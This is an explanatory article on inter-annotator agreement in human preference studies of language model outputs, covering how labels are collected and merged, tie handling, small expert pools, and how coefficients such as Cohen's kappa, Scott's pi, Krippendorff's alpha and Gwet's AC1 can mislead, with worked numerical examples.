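# Inter-annotator agreement and small expert annotator pools in human preference studies

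## How preference studies collect human judgements, and why agreement is measured

In a human preference study, people judge the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Usually a person reads a prompt and two responses, then says which response is better. Researchers use these studies for questions that have no answer key and that a program cannot easily check, such as which of two summaries is more useful. The people who judge are *raters* (many papers say annotators), and each thing they judge is an *item*, usually a prompt with one or two responses.

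Raters often disagree, so researchers give at least some items to more than one person and report inter-annotator agreement, which measures how closely their labels match. High agreement suggests that repeating the labelling would give similar results, though how much a reader can rely on it depends on how the labels were produced.

### One prompt and two responses

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, published the full instructions they gave their raters, so readers can follow one item through the study. The prompt asks for a long research report. To create it, software linked facts from web pages into a network, and a language model turned a path through that network into a question. Several models then wrote reports. Human reviewers and an automatic checker removed reports with plain factual errors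 or muddled citations and kept the best two, so the raters compared only decent reports. Lv and colleagues wanted close pairs because they needed the labels for training, and a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. Raters also tend to disagree more on close pairs than on random ones.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, sampling within groups defined by language or by topic and complexity, and paired responses from two different models. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter any prompt they like and judge the two anonymous models that answer.

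The pair of reports then goes to at least three of 16 hired experts. Each expert has a master's degree or higher and passed a trial by matching at least 80% of the authors' agreed "gold" labels on 20 practice pairs. Lv and colleagues say the trial aligns how raters read the criteria without imposing one taste. But it also excludes people who disagree with the authors too often, which probably raises agreement among those who remain.

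The rater sees the prompt and two reports side by side, labelled "Report 1" and "Report 2", in random order and with the model names hidden. The rater reads both in full, compares them for fit to the request, usefulness, completeness and coherence, then picks one and justifies the choice in at least one sentence. Lv and colleagues warn raters that a longer report is not automatically better. They expect each pair to take 10 to 15 minutes and flag any completed in under three.

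The information raters are given can change what they are judging. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters also saw the correct answer and a short criterion to apply, so their choices were closer to grading than to stating a preference.

### Comparisons, ratings and attributes

Lv and colleagues collect judgements as *pairwise comparisons*. The main alternative is a *rating*, in which the rater scores one response alone, say from 1 to 5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes relative judgements as the usual basis for training, with ratings often kept as extra information. One argument for comparison, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, is that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put an absolute number on either.

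Studies can also combine the two forms. A rater may compare two responses on a graded scale, with steps such as "slightly better" and "much better" in each direction, or rank several responses at once. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts order three reports, and each ordering counts as three pairwise comparisons. Because these comparisons come from a single ordering, they cannot contradict one another, as three separate judgements could.

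An overall preference does not show why a rater chose one response over another, so many studies also ask about *attributes*, named properties such as factual accuracy or assertiveness, each with a written definition that tells the rater when a response has it. The order of the questions matters because a rater who has just scored a response high on five attributes may feel bound to prefer it, and a rater who has already chosen a winner may raise its attribute scores to match. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, raters submit their overall choice, and the software locks it before showing them six questions that are more specific. This prevents the later answers from changing the overall choice, but the choice can still influence those answers.

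### Ties

Studies differ in how they let raters handle pairs that are too close to call. Lv and colleagues require a choice. Wang and colleagues use a six-point scale with no midpoint, plus an option for pairs in which neither response is valid. The speech study offers "both good" and "both bad", which a single "tie" option would not distinguish.

Analysts have to decide how to count ties. Suppose model A wins 45 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 35, and raters call 20 a tie. If the analyst drops the ties, A wins 56% of the remaining comparisons. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, A's win rate is 55%. If a tie counts as not winning, A's win rate is 45%, and a hurried reader may conclude that A lost. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties because they carry no information about the direction of preference, and treats the resulting analysis as a best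 case.

It is unclear what a tie means. Rating systems that come from chess treat a tie as evidence that the players are equally strong, and move their scores closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a tie between two language models more often indicates a question easy enough for both to get right, whatever their strength.

### From several labels to one

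Three experts have now judged the pair of reports, and two of them preferred Report 1. Their preference becomes the *majority label*, and the third expert's view is not recorded in the final data. When three experts must each choose one of two reports, there is always a majority. An even number of experts can tie, and Lv and colleagues discard a pair that still has no majority after a fourth rater has judged it.

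The problem is much bigger when each group has only two raters per item. MultiPref, a public dataset that Jha examines in *Whose Gold?* (2026), has two labels from crowdworkers and two from experts for every item. When the two experts disagree, there is no majority, so the analyst's tie-break rule determines the "expert label". Jha's main analysis avoids such rules by keeping only items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, but these are the easier items.

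Ratings on a graded scale can be averaged instead of decided by vote, and the two methods can give different results. Wang and colleagues collect three to five labels per item, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), then average the three closest labels and round the result. If those labels are −1, 1 and 1, a majority vote favours the second response, but the average is a third, which rounds to zero. The item is therefore recorded as a tie, although raters could not choose a tie themselves. Wang and colleagues publish such items but exclude them from training. They also remove items whose three closest labels are still far apart. Agreement calculated after steps like these describes the remaining labels, not how often the raters originally agreed.

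Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that it is common to collect three to five labels per item and merge them before release. Merging makes a dataset simpler to use but can make agreement impossible to study, because calculating agreement requires at least two labels on the same item and, for most purposes, a record of who gave each one. Jha could not use two other well-known datasets, PRISM and HelpSteer2, because each PRISM conversation has a single participant and HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores with no rater identities.

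### What the labels are for

Researchers can use the finished labels to train a *reward model*, which learns to score responses as the raters would. Its scores then steer the training of a language model. Each item enters the reward model's training with a single label that marks one response as the winner and the other as the loser. Nobody averages out random mistakes beforehand, though they may partly cancel out across the thousands of labels used in training. The reward model also learns any leaning that most raters share.

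Ranking models is different because it averages many judgements. A leaderboard reports each model's share of wins over many items, or a score fitted to all the wins and losses. If raters' errors are random, those in favour of a model tend to cancel those against it. A *system-level* result such as a ranking can therefore be stable even when many of the *item-level* labels behind it are doubtful.

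Researchers also use human labels to check an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels items in place of a human rater at a fraction of the cost. The usual check counts the items on which the judge's verdict matches the human majority label. This check also relies on a single label per item, so a poor human label can cause a correct verdict to be counted as an error. Some studies compare rankings too. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares LLM judges with human votes on both individual verdicts and the order in which they rank the systems. Because these are different tests, a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless researchers state which test the judge passed and how they combined the human labels.

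### Who the raters are

*Crowdworkers* are people without special qualifications who do short tasks for pay, usually through an online platform. They are numerous and comparatively cheap to hire, so a study can spread its items over hundreds of people. Visitors to public leaderboards are similarly numerous and varied, but they are unpaid and choose their own prompts.

*Hired experts* judge material that a layperson cannot, such as medical answers, legal drafts or program code. Few people qualify, their time is expensive, and each judgement takes long. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, who spent about 242 hours judging responses to 30 legal tasks. Yang and colleagues valued the law-firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and the others' at $125, a total of roughly $48,500, although much of the work was unpaid. At such prices most academic groups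 will settle for a handful of experts, but a company can afford more. Wang and colleagues, at the chip maker NVIDIA, worked through two contractors and had more than 6,400 raters, who needed a relevant degree for science items and work experience for code.

*Author-annotators* are raters who also wrote the study. There are few of them because papers have few authors. They are available immediately, cost nothing extra, and know the attribute definitions because they drafted them. The main objection to using them is that they also know what results they hope to find.

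In practice, the roles of authors and outside raters overlap. Lv and colleagues hired their experts but selected them by how well they agreed with the authors' own labels. In a pilot for *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), two raters from outside the author team judged twenty pairs of reports. An author who could not see which system had written which report then chose the final label for each pair on which the raters disagreed.

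### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of *reliability*, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, but it does not establish *validity*, the degree to which the measurement captures what it is supposed to.

Two raters comparing 50 pairs of answers for factual accuracy could agree on every pair without checking any facts. They might both always pick the longer answer, perhaps because it looks more thorough. If the longer answer is more accurate in 35 pairs but padded with errors in the other 15, both raters mislabel those 15. A third rater who checks every fact would agree with them on only 35 pairs, and so would lower the measured agreement despite labelling more accurately.

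The labels alone would not reveal the fault. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on scoring with language models, demonstrates this by simulating data with a built-in preference for length, which checks of consistency and agreement do not detect. Vague or crude instructions can have a similar effect. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) points out that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement because a crude rule is easy for everyone to follow in the same way.

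Preferring longer answers is not always a mistake. Yang and colleagues note that good legal work often deals with exceptions and fine distinctions, which take more words to explain. To test whether the preference was a mistake or reflected this need for detail, they used a method that did not rely on agreement figures. They regenerated the weaker response in some pairs so that the length order reversed, then had lawyers judge the new pairs.

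Low agreement can reflect rater error or real differences in taste. If two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them is wrong, and labels with many such conflicts cannot be valid. But two raters who disagree about which of two poems is better may both be reporting their taste correctly. Preference studies include both kinds of question, often within a single item.

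### Sampling items and sampling people

Every preference study samples prompts from all those that people might write, and raters from all the people who might judge the responses. Lee includes both in defining what a comparison measures, which is the chance that a randomly sampled evaluator prefers one model's response over another's when the prompt is drawn from a fixed distribution. Real studies seldom choose raters at random. They use whoever is available through the platform, within the budget or among nearby colleagues.

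A result can therefore fail to carry over to other items or to other raters. A thousand raters who judge ten cooking questions may tell us a good deal about cooking and nothing about tax law. A shortage of raters is easier to miss, because a few people can produce a large number of judgements. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked three fluent Bangla speakers to rate how well emojis chosen by eight systems matched the emotion of 290 sentences. Every speaker rated every combination, which produced 6,960 ratings from a sample of only three Bangla speakers.

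Rating more sentences does not correct for the tastes of a small panel. If two of three raters like heavy emoji use, they will keep favouring it, and the ranking will look more stable as they rate more sentences. A different panel might reverse it. An analyst can treat the three raters as the only people of interest, in which case the conclusion applies only to them, or as a sample from a wider population, in which case the differences between them become part of the uncertainty. Pandita and colleagues take the second approach, resampling once over items and once over raters to see how far a result shifts when either changes.

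Close agreement within a panel is some evidence that other people would judge the same way, but only to the extent that the panel's members differ from one another in the ways the wider population does. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely and share the same biases. Three colleagues from one laboratory, trained on the same examples, may well give matching labels, but a rater from elsewhere may disagree with them.

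## How agreement coefficients are calculated, and where they mislead

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of responses and must name a winner for each. They agree on response A for 40 pairs and on response B for 35. On 15 pairs Rater 1 chooses A and Rater 2 chooses B, and on the remaining 10 the choices are reversed. Their *raw agreement*, the share of items they label the same way, is 75 out of 100, or 0.75.

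Raw agreement can mislead because two people who never read the responses would still agree some of the time. How often they would do so depends on how many labels there are and how evenly people use them. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain both effects in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Two people who pick at random agree on half the items when there are two labels and on a third when there are three. If both use the same label for 95% of items, they agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement on such items is slightly below chance.

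*Chance-corrected agreement* removes this head start. Most of the coefficients in use have the same form:

coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters reached above chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached above chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the same agreement as chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For the 100 pairs above, chance agreement is about 0.50, so the raters reached 0.25 out of a possible 0.50 above chance, which gives a coefficient of about 0.50.

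The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement, which nobody can observe. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that the estimate always comes from a model of how people would label if they were not responding to the items. The choice of model hardly matters when raters use the labels about equally often, but it can affect the coefficient more than the raters' actual labels do when one label dominates.

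### Kappa and pi

Cohen's *kappa*, introduced by Jacob Cohen in 1960, measures agreement between two raters who label the same items. Its chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each guessed at random but kept their own label frequencies. In the example, Rater 1 chose A on 55 pairs and Rater 2 on 50. Guessing at those rates, they would both choose A on 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the pairs and both choose B on 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50, and kappa is also 0.50.

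Scott's *pi* (1955) is also for two raters, but it calculates chance agreement as if both guessed from the same label frequencies, which the analyst gets by pooling their labels. Here 105 of the 200 labels are A, a share of 0.525, so chance agreement is 0.525² + 0.475² = 0.501 and pi is 0.499.

The two results are nearly the same because the raters choose A at similar rates. The gap is larger if Rater 1 chooses A on 80 pairs and Rater 2 on only 40. Suppose they both choose A on 40 pairs and both choose B on 20, and on the other 40 Rater 1 chooses A and Rater 2 chooses B. Raw agreement is 0.60. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.44, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Scott's is 0.52, which gives a pi of 0.17. Kappa is higher because Cohen's formula takes Rater 1's preference for A as given, so the disagreement caused by that preference lowers kappa less than it lowers pi. Kappa is never lower than pi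 on the same data.

According to Artstein and Poesio, pi estimates how often two arbitrary raters would agree by chance, while kappa estimates how often the two particular raters in a study would. Some statisticians have recommended kappa whenever raters' frequencies differ, on the grounds that pi assumes they are alike, which Artstein and Poesio call a misconception. If two people label a sample to show that a procedure will be reliable when others use it, pi is the better choice, because a new rater may have a different bias and the coefficient should count the resulting disagreement. Kappa is useful when the particular raters matter. For example, when an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both say "buy", their shared advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. Most preference studies are meant to support conclusions about raters beyond the two hired, which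 favours pi. Artstein and Poesio add that the difference between the two coefficients is usually small in practice and shrinks as the number of raters grows.

### Three or more raters, and missing labels

In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended the calculation to more than two annotators. His coefficient is called *Fleiss' kappa*, but it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, because it uses everyone's pooled labels to calculate chance agreement. The name still causes confusion when papers report "kappa" without saying which one.

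With more than two raters, raw agreement on an item is the share of rater pairs whose labels match. If three raters split two to one, only one of the three pairs matches, so the item scores a third. Suppose three raters choosing between two options are unanimous on 60 of 100 comparisons and split on the other 40. Their average agreement is (60 + 40/3)/100, or 73%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.47 if the two options are chosen equally often overall. Researchers could also accurately report that the raters were unanimous 60% of the time, or that every item had a majority. Agreement on an item can't be zero here, because at least two of three raters must match when there are only two options.

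Fleiss' formula needs the same number of labels on every item, but not the same people, which suits crowdwork. It fails when some items have three labels and others two. *Krippendorff's alpha* is the usual choice then. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all the labels differ. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with ordered scales. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers label 12 items and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. One item has only one label, which is excluded because there is no other label to compare it with. The remaining 40 labels each count once, whether their item has two labels or four, and alpha is 0.743. The formula doesn't correct for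 why labels are missing, so if raters skip the items they find hardest, alpha will be too high.

Krippendorff's alpha pools the raters' labels, as Scott's pi does, and Artstein and Poesio show mathematically that the two are nearly equal. James describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two raters, unordered labels and no missing labels, but the formulas do not support this. For the two raters with different habits, alpha is 0.17, the same as pi to two decimals, while kappa is 0.29.

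Krippendorff's alpha differs from Scott's pi by a correction for small samples. Pi in effect allows a label to pair with itself, which alpha excludes. According to Menzner and Leidner, this makes alpha's expected disagreement larger than pi's by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the total number of labels. The effect is negligible with 200 labels but can be large with 20. In Krippendorff's example, two observers match on six items out of ten, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a pi of 0.048.

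### When one label is rare

Two raters mark whether each of 100 responses contains an invented citation. They both say "no" on 88 and "yes" on 2. Only Rater 1 says "yes" on 5 responses, and only Rater 2 does on another 5. Raw agreement is 0.90.

Each rater said "yes" 7 times. Chance agreement under Cohen's model is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, so kappa is 0.03/0.13, or 0.23. Pi is also 0.23, because the raters said "yes" equally often. Another coefficient, *Gwet's AC1*, is 0.89. A reader could think the labels are nearly worthless or nearly perfect, depending on which coefficient the paper reported.

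Kappa is low because the raters seldom found the same invented citations. Artstein and Poesio show that when a label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's "yes" items that the other also marked "yes". Here that share is 2 out of 7, or 0.29, and a small further term lowers kappa to 0.23. Artstein and Poesio accept that such labels may be mostly correct and still have a low coefficient. They think this is appropriate because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and raters who said "no" to everything would also agree and be mostly correct.

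The statistician Kilem Gwet objects to the model of chance. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet pi is −0.03. Gwet's alternative assumes that raters guess only on items where they do not know the answer, and that each guess is a fair coin toss. If at least one rater is guessing, the two agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one is guessing.

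Nobody can see which labels are guesses, so Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from the label frequencies. If every label were a coin toss, about half would be "yes", so Gwet infers less guessing the further the labels are from an even split. The estimated probability of guessing is 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of "yes" labels. It equals 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when all the labels are the same. AC1's chance agreement is half this estimate, 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.07, the estimated probability of guessing is 26%, chance agreement is 0.13, and AC1 is 0.77/0.87, or 0.885. For more than two labels, the formula for chance agreement in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds up p(1 − p) over all the labels and divides by the number of labels minus one. The result never exceeds 0.5.

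In the example, chance agreement is 0.87 for pi and 0.13 for AC1. Menzner and Leidner show that these two values always add up to 1 when there are two labels. As one label gets rarer, chance agreement rises towards 1 for pi and falls towards 0 for AC1, so the gap between the coefficients widens even if the raters agree as often as before.

Gwet's argument looks strong if the question is how careful the raters are. If two raters each correctly label 95% of the "yes" items and 95% of the "no" items, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of items however common the attribute is. But by Gwet's equations, their kappa falls from 0.81 when half the items have the attribute to 0.45 when one in twenty does and 0.14 when one in a hundred does, even though their accuracy is the same. Kappa can also change a lot with a single label when the attribute is rare. If Rater 2 had said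 "yes" to just one more of the responses that Rater 1 marked, kappa in the citation example would have risen from 0.23 to 0.35, while AC1 would have risen from 0.885 to 0.896.

But the kappa of 0.14 for these imaginary raters correctly indicates a problem with their labels. If one of them reviews 1,000 responses, 10 of which contain an invented citation, the rater will mark about 59, and only 9 or 10 of those marks will be correct. The labels are therefore of little use for finding invented citations.

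Worse, AC1 can be high even when the raters have not looked at the items. Menzner and Leidner note that it can be positive for raters who label at random and independently, with the same skewed frequencies. If two people each say "yes" to a random 7% of responses, they agree on 87% of them. Their kappa is 0 and their AC1 is 0.85, not much below the 0.89 of the raters who actually judged the responses. This happens because Gwet assumes that raters who guess toss a coin, but a bored rater looking for rare errors is much more likely to say "no".

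The choice of coefficient depends on what the labels are for. If a study counts or collects rare cases, kappa, pi or alpha is more relevant. If raters are spot-checking material that is nearly all sound, AC1 is more stable, but a high value is no evidence that they would notice a fault. It also helps to report agreement on each label separately, as Menzner and Leidner suggest. In the citation example, the raters gave 14 "yes" labels and 4 of them had a match, so *positive agreement* is 0.29. For "no", agreement is 176 out of 186, or 0.95. Low agreement on "yes" alongside high agreement on "no" helps explain why the coefficients differ, which neither coefficient shows by itself.

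### The PairPref case

Kappa can be 0 even when annotators agree on almost every item. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preference only in situations where it fits. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 paired situations. When they judged whether each pair was a properly controlled comparison, one accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, which gave 99.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.

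Kappa had to be 0 here because one annotator accepted every pair. In that case, raw agreement is the share of pairs the other annotator accepts. Cohen's chance agreement is the same share, so the numerator of kappa (raw agreement minus chance agreement) is always zero. Kappa would also have been 0 if the second annotator had rejected half the pairs.

The other questions in the same check make a useful comparison:

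| What the annotators judged | Judgements | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the pair a properly controlled comparison? | 200 | 99.5% | 0 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |

The preference was meant to apply in about half of the situations, so three disagreements in 400 barely lower kappa. One annotator judged the request unnatural in three situations and the other in six, but they never flagged the same one. Both annotators said the preference was still valid in every situation, so chance agreement is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

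AC1 for the controlled-pairs question would be 0.995, which is no more informative than 0. With only one rejection in 200, it is impossible to tell from the labels whether the annotators would have caught faulty pairs or accepted anything. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions. Finding out would require including some pairs with known faults.

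### What researchers do about it

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, gives raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, including a kappa of 0.000 where one annotator used a single label. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which raters agreed about 13 of 14 models. It also gives 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed about all 14, which cannot be right, because kappa under complete agreement is 1, or undefined if the raters gave every model the same label. Some software may report zero when kappa is undefined.

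Other studies omit kappa. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, reports only raw agreement and AC1 for its quality checks. For animal videos these are 90% and 0.885, the same as in the citation example. If the checkers had two options and the 90% is not rounded, Scott's pi would be 0.23. AC1 is a defensible choice for a check that most items pass, but readers who see only these two figures will probably not guess that Scott's pi could be so low.

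*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of LLM judges, omits kappa from its tests of human preferences because the labels are lopsided by design. It uses both AC1 and *PABAK*, which sets chance agreement at one half regardless of how the raters label. The citation example has a PABAK of 0.80. The older coefficient *S* handles any number of labels by setting chance agreement at one divided by that number. Scott objected in 1955 that researchers could raise S by adding labels nobody uses. With 70% agreement, S is 0.55 on a three-label form and 0.63 on a five-label form, even if no rater uses the two extra labels.

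In a pairwise comparison, an analyst can remove a lopsided distribution of labels, and so raise kappa, by recording the same choices differently. Suppose two raters both prefer model X to model Y on 88 prompts, both prefer Y on 2, and disagree on the other 10, with each rater preferring X on 5 of them. If the analyst records which model each rater chose, kappa is 0.23. But most studies show the two responses in random order, so if the analyst records "left" or "right" instead, each label covers about half the choices, chance agreement drops to 0.50, and kappa rises to about 0.80. Recording by side sets the chance baseline at blind guessing, while recording by model sets it at guessing with the knowledge that X usually wins. When raters cannot see the models' names, blind guessing seems the fairer baseline for their agreement on individual comparisons. Researchers should report how they recorded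 the choices, because the two kappas are not comparable.

Pooling several attributes into one figure can also hide disagreement on the difficult ones. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animal they see, but they all agree that it is not a horse, a cow or a pig, so adding those animals to the checklist raises average agreement without increasing agreement about the rabbit and the duck. Nine attributes that almost never occur will have the same effect in a list of twelve. The coefficients also weight attributes differently. In a pooled pi, an attribute that raters mark half the time has a weight of 0.50 and one they mark 2% of the time has a weight of 0.04. In a pooled AC1 the weights are 0.50 and 0.96, so the rarest attributes have the most influence on the result. Agreement on absence is sometimes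 important, as when aircraft engineers check a list of possible defects, but for most studies of model responses it is safer to report each attribute separately.

### Ties

A tie option adds a third label, which can be counted in several ways. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. Both choose A on 35, both choose B on 30, and both call a tie on 5. They choose opposite winners on 12, and on the other 18 one calls a tie while the other chooses a winner.

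If ties count as a label, the two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs. If the analyst drops every pair that either rater called a tie, 77 pairs remain, and the raters agree on 65 of them, or 84%. Calculating kappa also requires each rater's label frequencies. This example assumes that the disagreements fall evenly between the two raters, so each chooses A 46 times, B 40 times and a tie 14 times.

| Tie rule | Pairs counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
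|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third label | 100 | 70% | 0.51 |
| Drop a pair if either rater called a tie | 77 | 84% | 0.69 |
| Drop a pair only if both raters called a tie | 95 | 68% | 0.45 |
| Half credit for a tie against a winner | 100 | 79% | 0.57 |
| Replace each tie with a coin toss (average result) | 100 | 76.5% | 0.53 |

Dropping every pair that either rater called a tie raises agreement because the raters agreed on only 5 of those 23 pairs. The 84% is accurate, but it measures only how often two raters pick the same winner when both pick one. Lee leaves out ties because they don't show which model people prefer. That makes sense for a win rate but works badly for agreement, because raters also disagree about whether a pair is too close to call. In this example, when one rater calls a tie, the other does so only 5 times out of 14.

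The coin-toss row shows roughly what would happen if the interface did not allow ties and raters picked at random whenever they could not decide. These raters would agree on about 76 or 77 pairs. A study that forces a choice can therefore report higher agreement than one that allows ties, even if raters in both judge the responses the same way.

### Ordered scales and weighted kappa

A graded five-point preference scale might offer "A much better", "A slightly better", "tie", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch as complete disagreement, so two annotators who choose "A much better" and "A slightly better" count as disagreeing as much as two who prefer different responses.

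*Weighted kappa*, which Cohen added in 1968 for two raters, gives partial credit. Each kind of mismatch has a penalty from 0 to 1. The coefficient is one minus the average penalty in the data divided by the average penalty that chance would give, with chance as in ordinary kappa. Under linear weights the penalty grows with the number of steps between the two labels, and under quadratic weights with the square of that number. On a five-point scale the credits, each one minus the penalty, are:

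| Steps apart | Linear credit | Quadratic credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

On a five-point preference scale, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are two steps apart, so quadratic weights give this pair of ratings 0.75 credit for agreement, even though the raters chose opposite winners. "A much better" and "tie" are also two steps apart and get the same credit.

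Partial credit does not raise the coefficient by itself, because the mismatches expected by chance earn credit too. Weighted kappa exceeds ordinary kappa only if the raters' actual mismatches are milder, on average, than those expected by chance. But it can still hide serious disagreement about which response is better. In a hypothetical example, two teams of two raters each label 100 pairs. Every rater says "A much better" 20 times, "A slightly better" 30 times, "B slightly better" 30 times and "B much better" 20 times, and the raters in each team give identical labels on 60 pairs. In the first team, all 40 mismatches are "A slightly better" against "B slightly better". In the second, the raters always agree on the winner and differ 40 times over whether it is much or slightly better. Both teams get the same weighted kappa under linear or quadratic weights, because their label counts are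 identical and every mismatch is one step on the scale.

| | Mismatches over who won | Mismatches over how much |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kappa, five labels | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Kappa on the winner alone | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The argument for using weights is that ordinary kappa does not distinguish between the teams. But a quadratic kappa of 0.64 makes the first team's agreement look respectable, even though its raters pick the same winner only 60% of the time and have a kappa of 0.20 on that question. The relevant figure is 0.20 if the labels will be used to train a reward model only on winners and losers, but the weighted figure is more relevant if analysts will average the ratings into a score.

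Even the numbering of the scale can change a weighted coefficient. The six-point scale that Wang and colleagues used runs from −3 to 3 with no zero. If an analyst calculates quadratic weights from those numbers, opposite slight preferences (−1 and 1) are two units apart out of a possible six and have an agreement weight of 0.89. If software renumbers the points from 1 to 6, the same preferences are one unit apart out of a possible five and have a weight of 0.96.

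Cohen left the choice of weights to the analyst, so a study can apply the full penalty whenever two annotators pick opposite winners and give partial credit when they differ only in degree. It should set the weights before anyone looks at the labels. Quadratic weights suit a scale whose neighbouring points are close in meaning. In the study of geospatial models, raters scored how easy the models are to obtain and run. When they disagreed, it was only by one level and always at the same boundary, so the quadratic kappa of 0.912 describes their agreement better than the lower unweighted kappa.

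Alpha handles ordered labels by giving more weight to disagreements between labels that are further apart. In Krippendorff's example with four observers, alpha is 0.743 if the five labels are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. The version for ranks treats two labels as further apart the more often raters used the labels between them. On a preference scale, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" would therefore be further apart in a study with many ties than in one with few. Gwet's coefficient for ordered labels is AC2.

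Weighting kappa does not solve the rare-label problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) studied software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments. On one measure, its two annotators used a single rating for most items, so both linear and quadratic kappas were unstable, and small changes could push them below zero. On another measure, a count that was well spread over its range, the linear kappa was 0.91 and the quadratic kappa was 0.85.

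### Which figures to report together

The table below lists the coefficients for unordered labels, with their values for the balanced choices at the start of this section and for the invented citations. The entries on missing labels follow James.

| Coefficient | Model of chance | Raters | Missing labels | Ordered version | Balanced choices | Rare attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | two, or the average over pairs | no | no | 0.75 | 0.90 |
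| Cohen's kappa | each rater guesses at their own label frequencies | two | no | weighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Scott's pi | both guess at the pooled frequencies | two | no | no | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Fleiss' kappa | all guess at the pooled frequencies | two or more, same number per item | no | no | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as pi, corrected for small samples | two or more | yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.24 |
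| Gwet's AC1 | occasional coin tosses, fewer when labels are lopsided | two or more | yes | AC2 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Because no single column of this table is enough, a preference study should report raw agreement, how often each rater used each label, one coefficient that suits the data, and how ties were handled. For two raters and unordered labels, pi or alpha is a sound default. If ratings are missing, the study should use alpha. For graded preferences, it should use weighted kappa or ordinal alpha, and also report agreement on the winner, ignoring strength of preference. When a label is rare, the study should report agreement on that label along with the coefficient.

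Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main coefficient in advance and add at least one other as a check, because it is otherwise too easy to calculate several and report the best. They regard kappa-type coefficients and AC1 as measuring different things, so replacing one with the other does not correct the first. For the same reason, verbal scales such as "moderate" or "substantial", which statisticians devised for kappa, do not transfer to AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes.

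James also recommends a confidence interval. Lu and colleagues calculate theirs by resampling the 200 pairs 5,000 times, keeping each pair's two situations together because judgements about them are related. For the question of whether a preference applies, the interval for kappa is 0.965 to 1.000.

An even simpler safeguard with two raters is to report the number of items for every combination of their labels. That takes four numbers for a yes-or-no attribute and nine for a comparison with ties. Readers can then calculate any of these coefficients themselves and see how they change under a different tie rule.

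## How often raters of model outputs agree, and what the figure means

Two people who compare the same pair of model responses usually agree 60% to 80% of the time. The figure depends on how different the responses are and whether the form allows ties.

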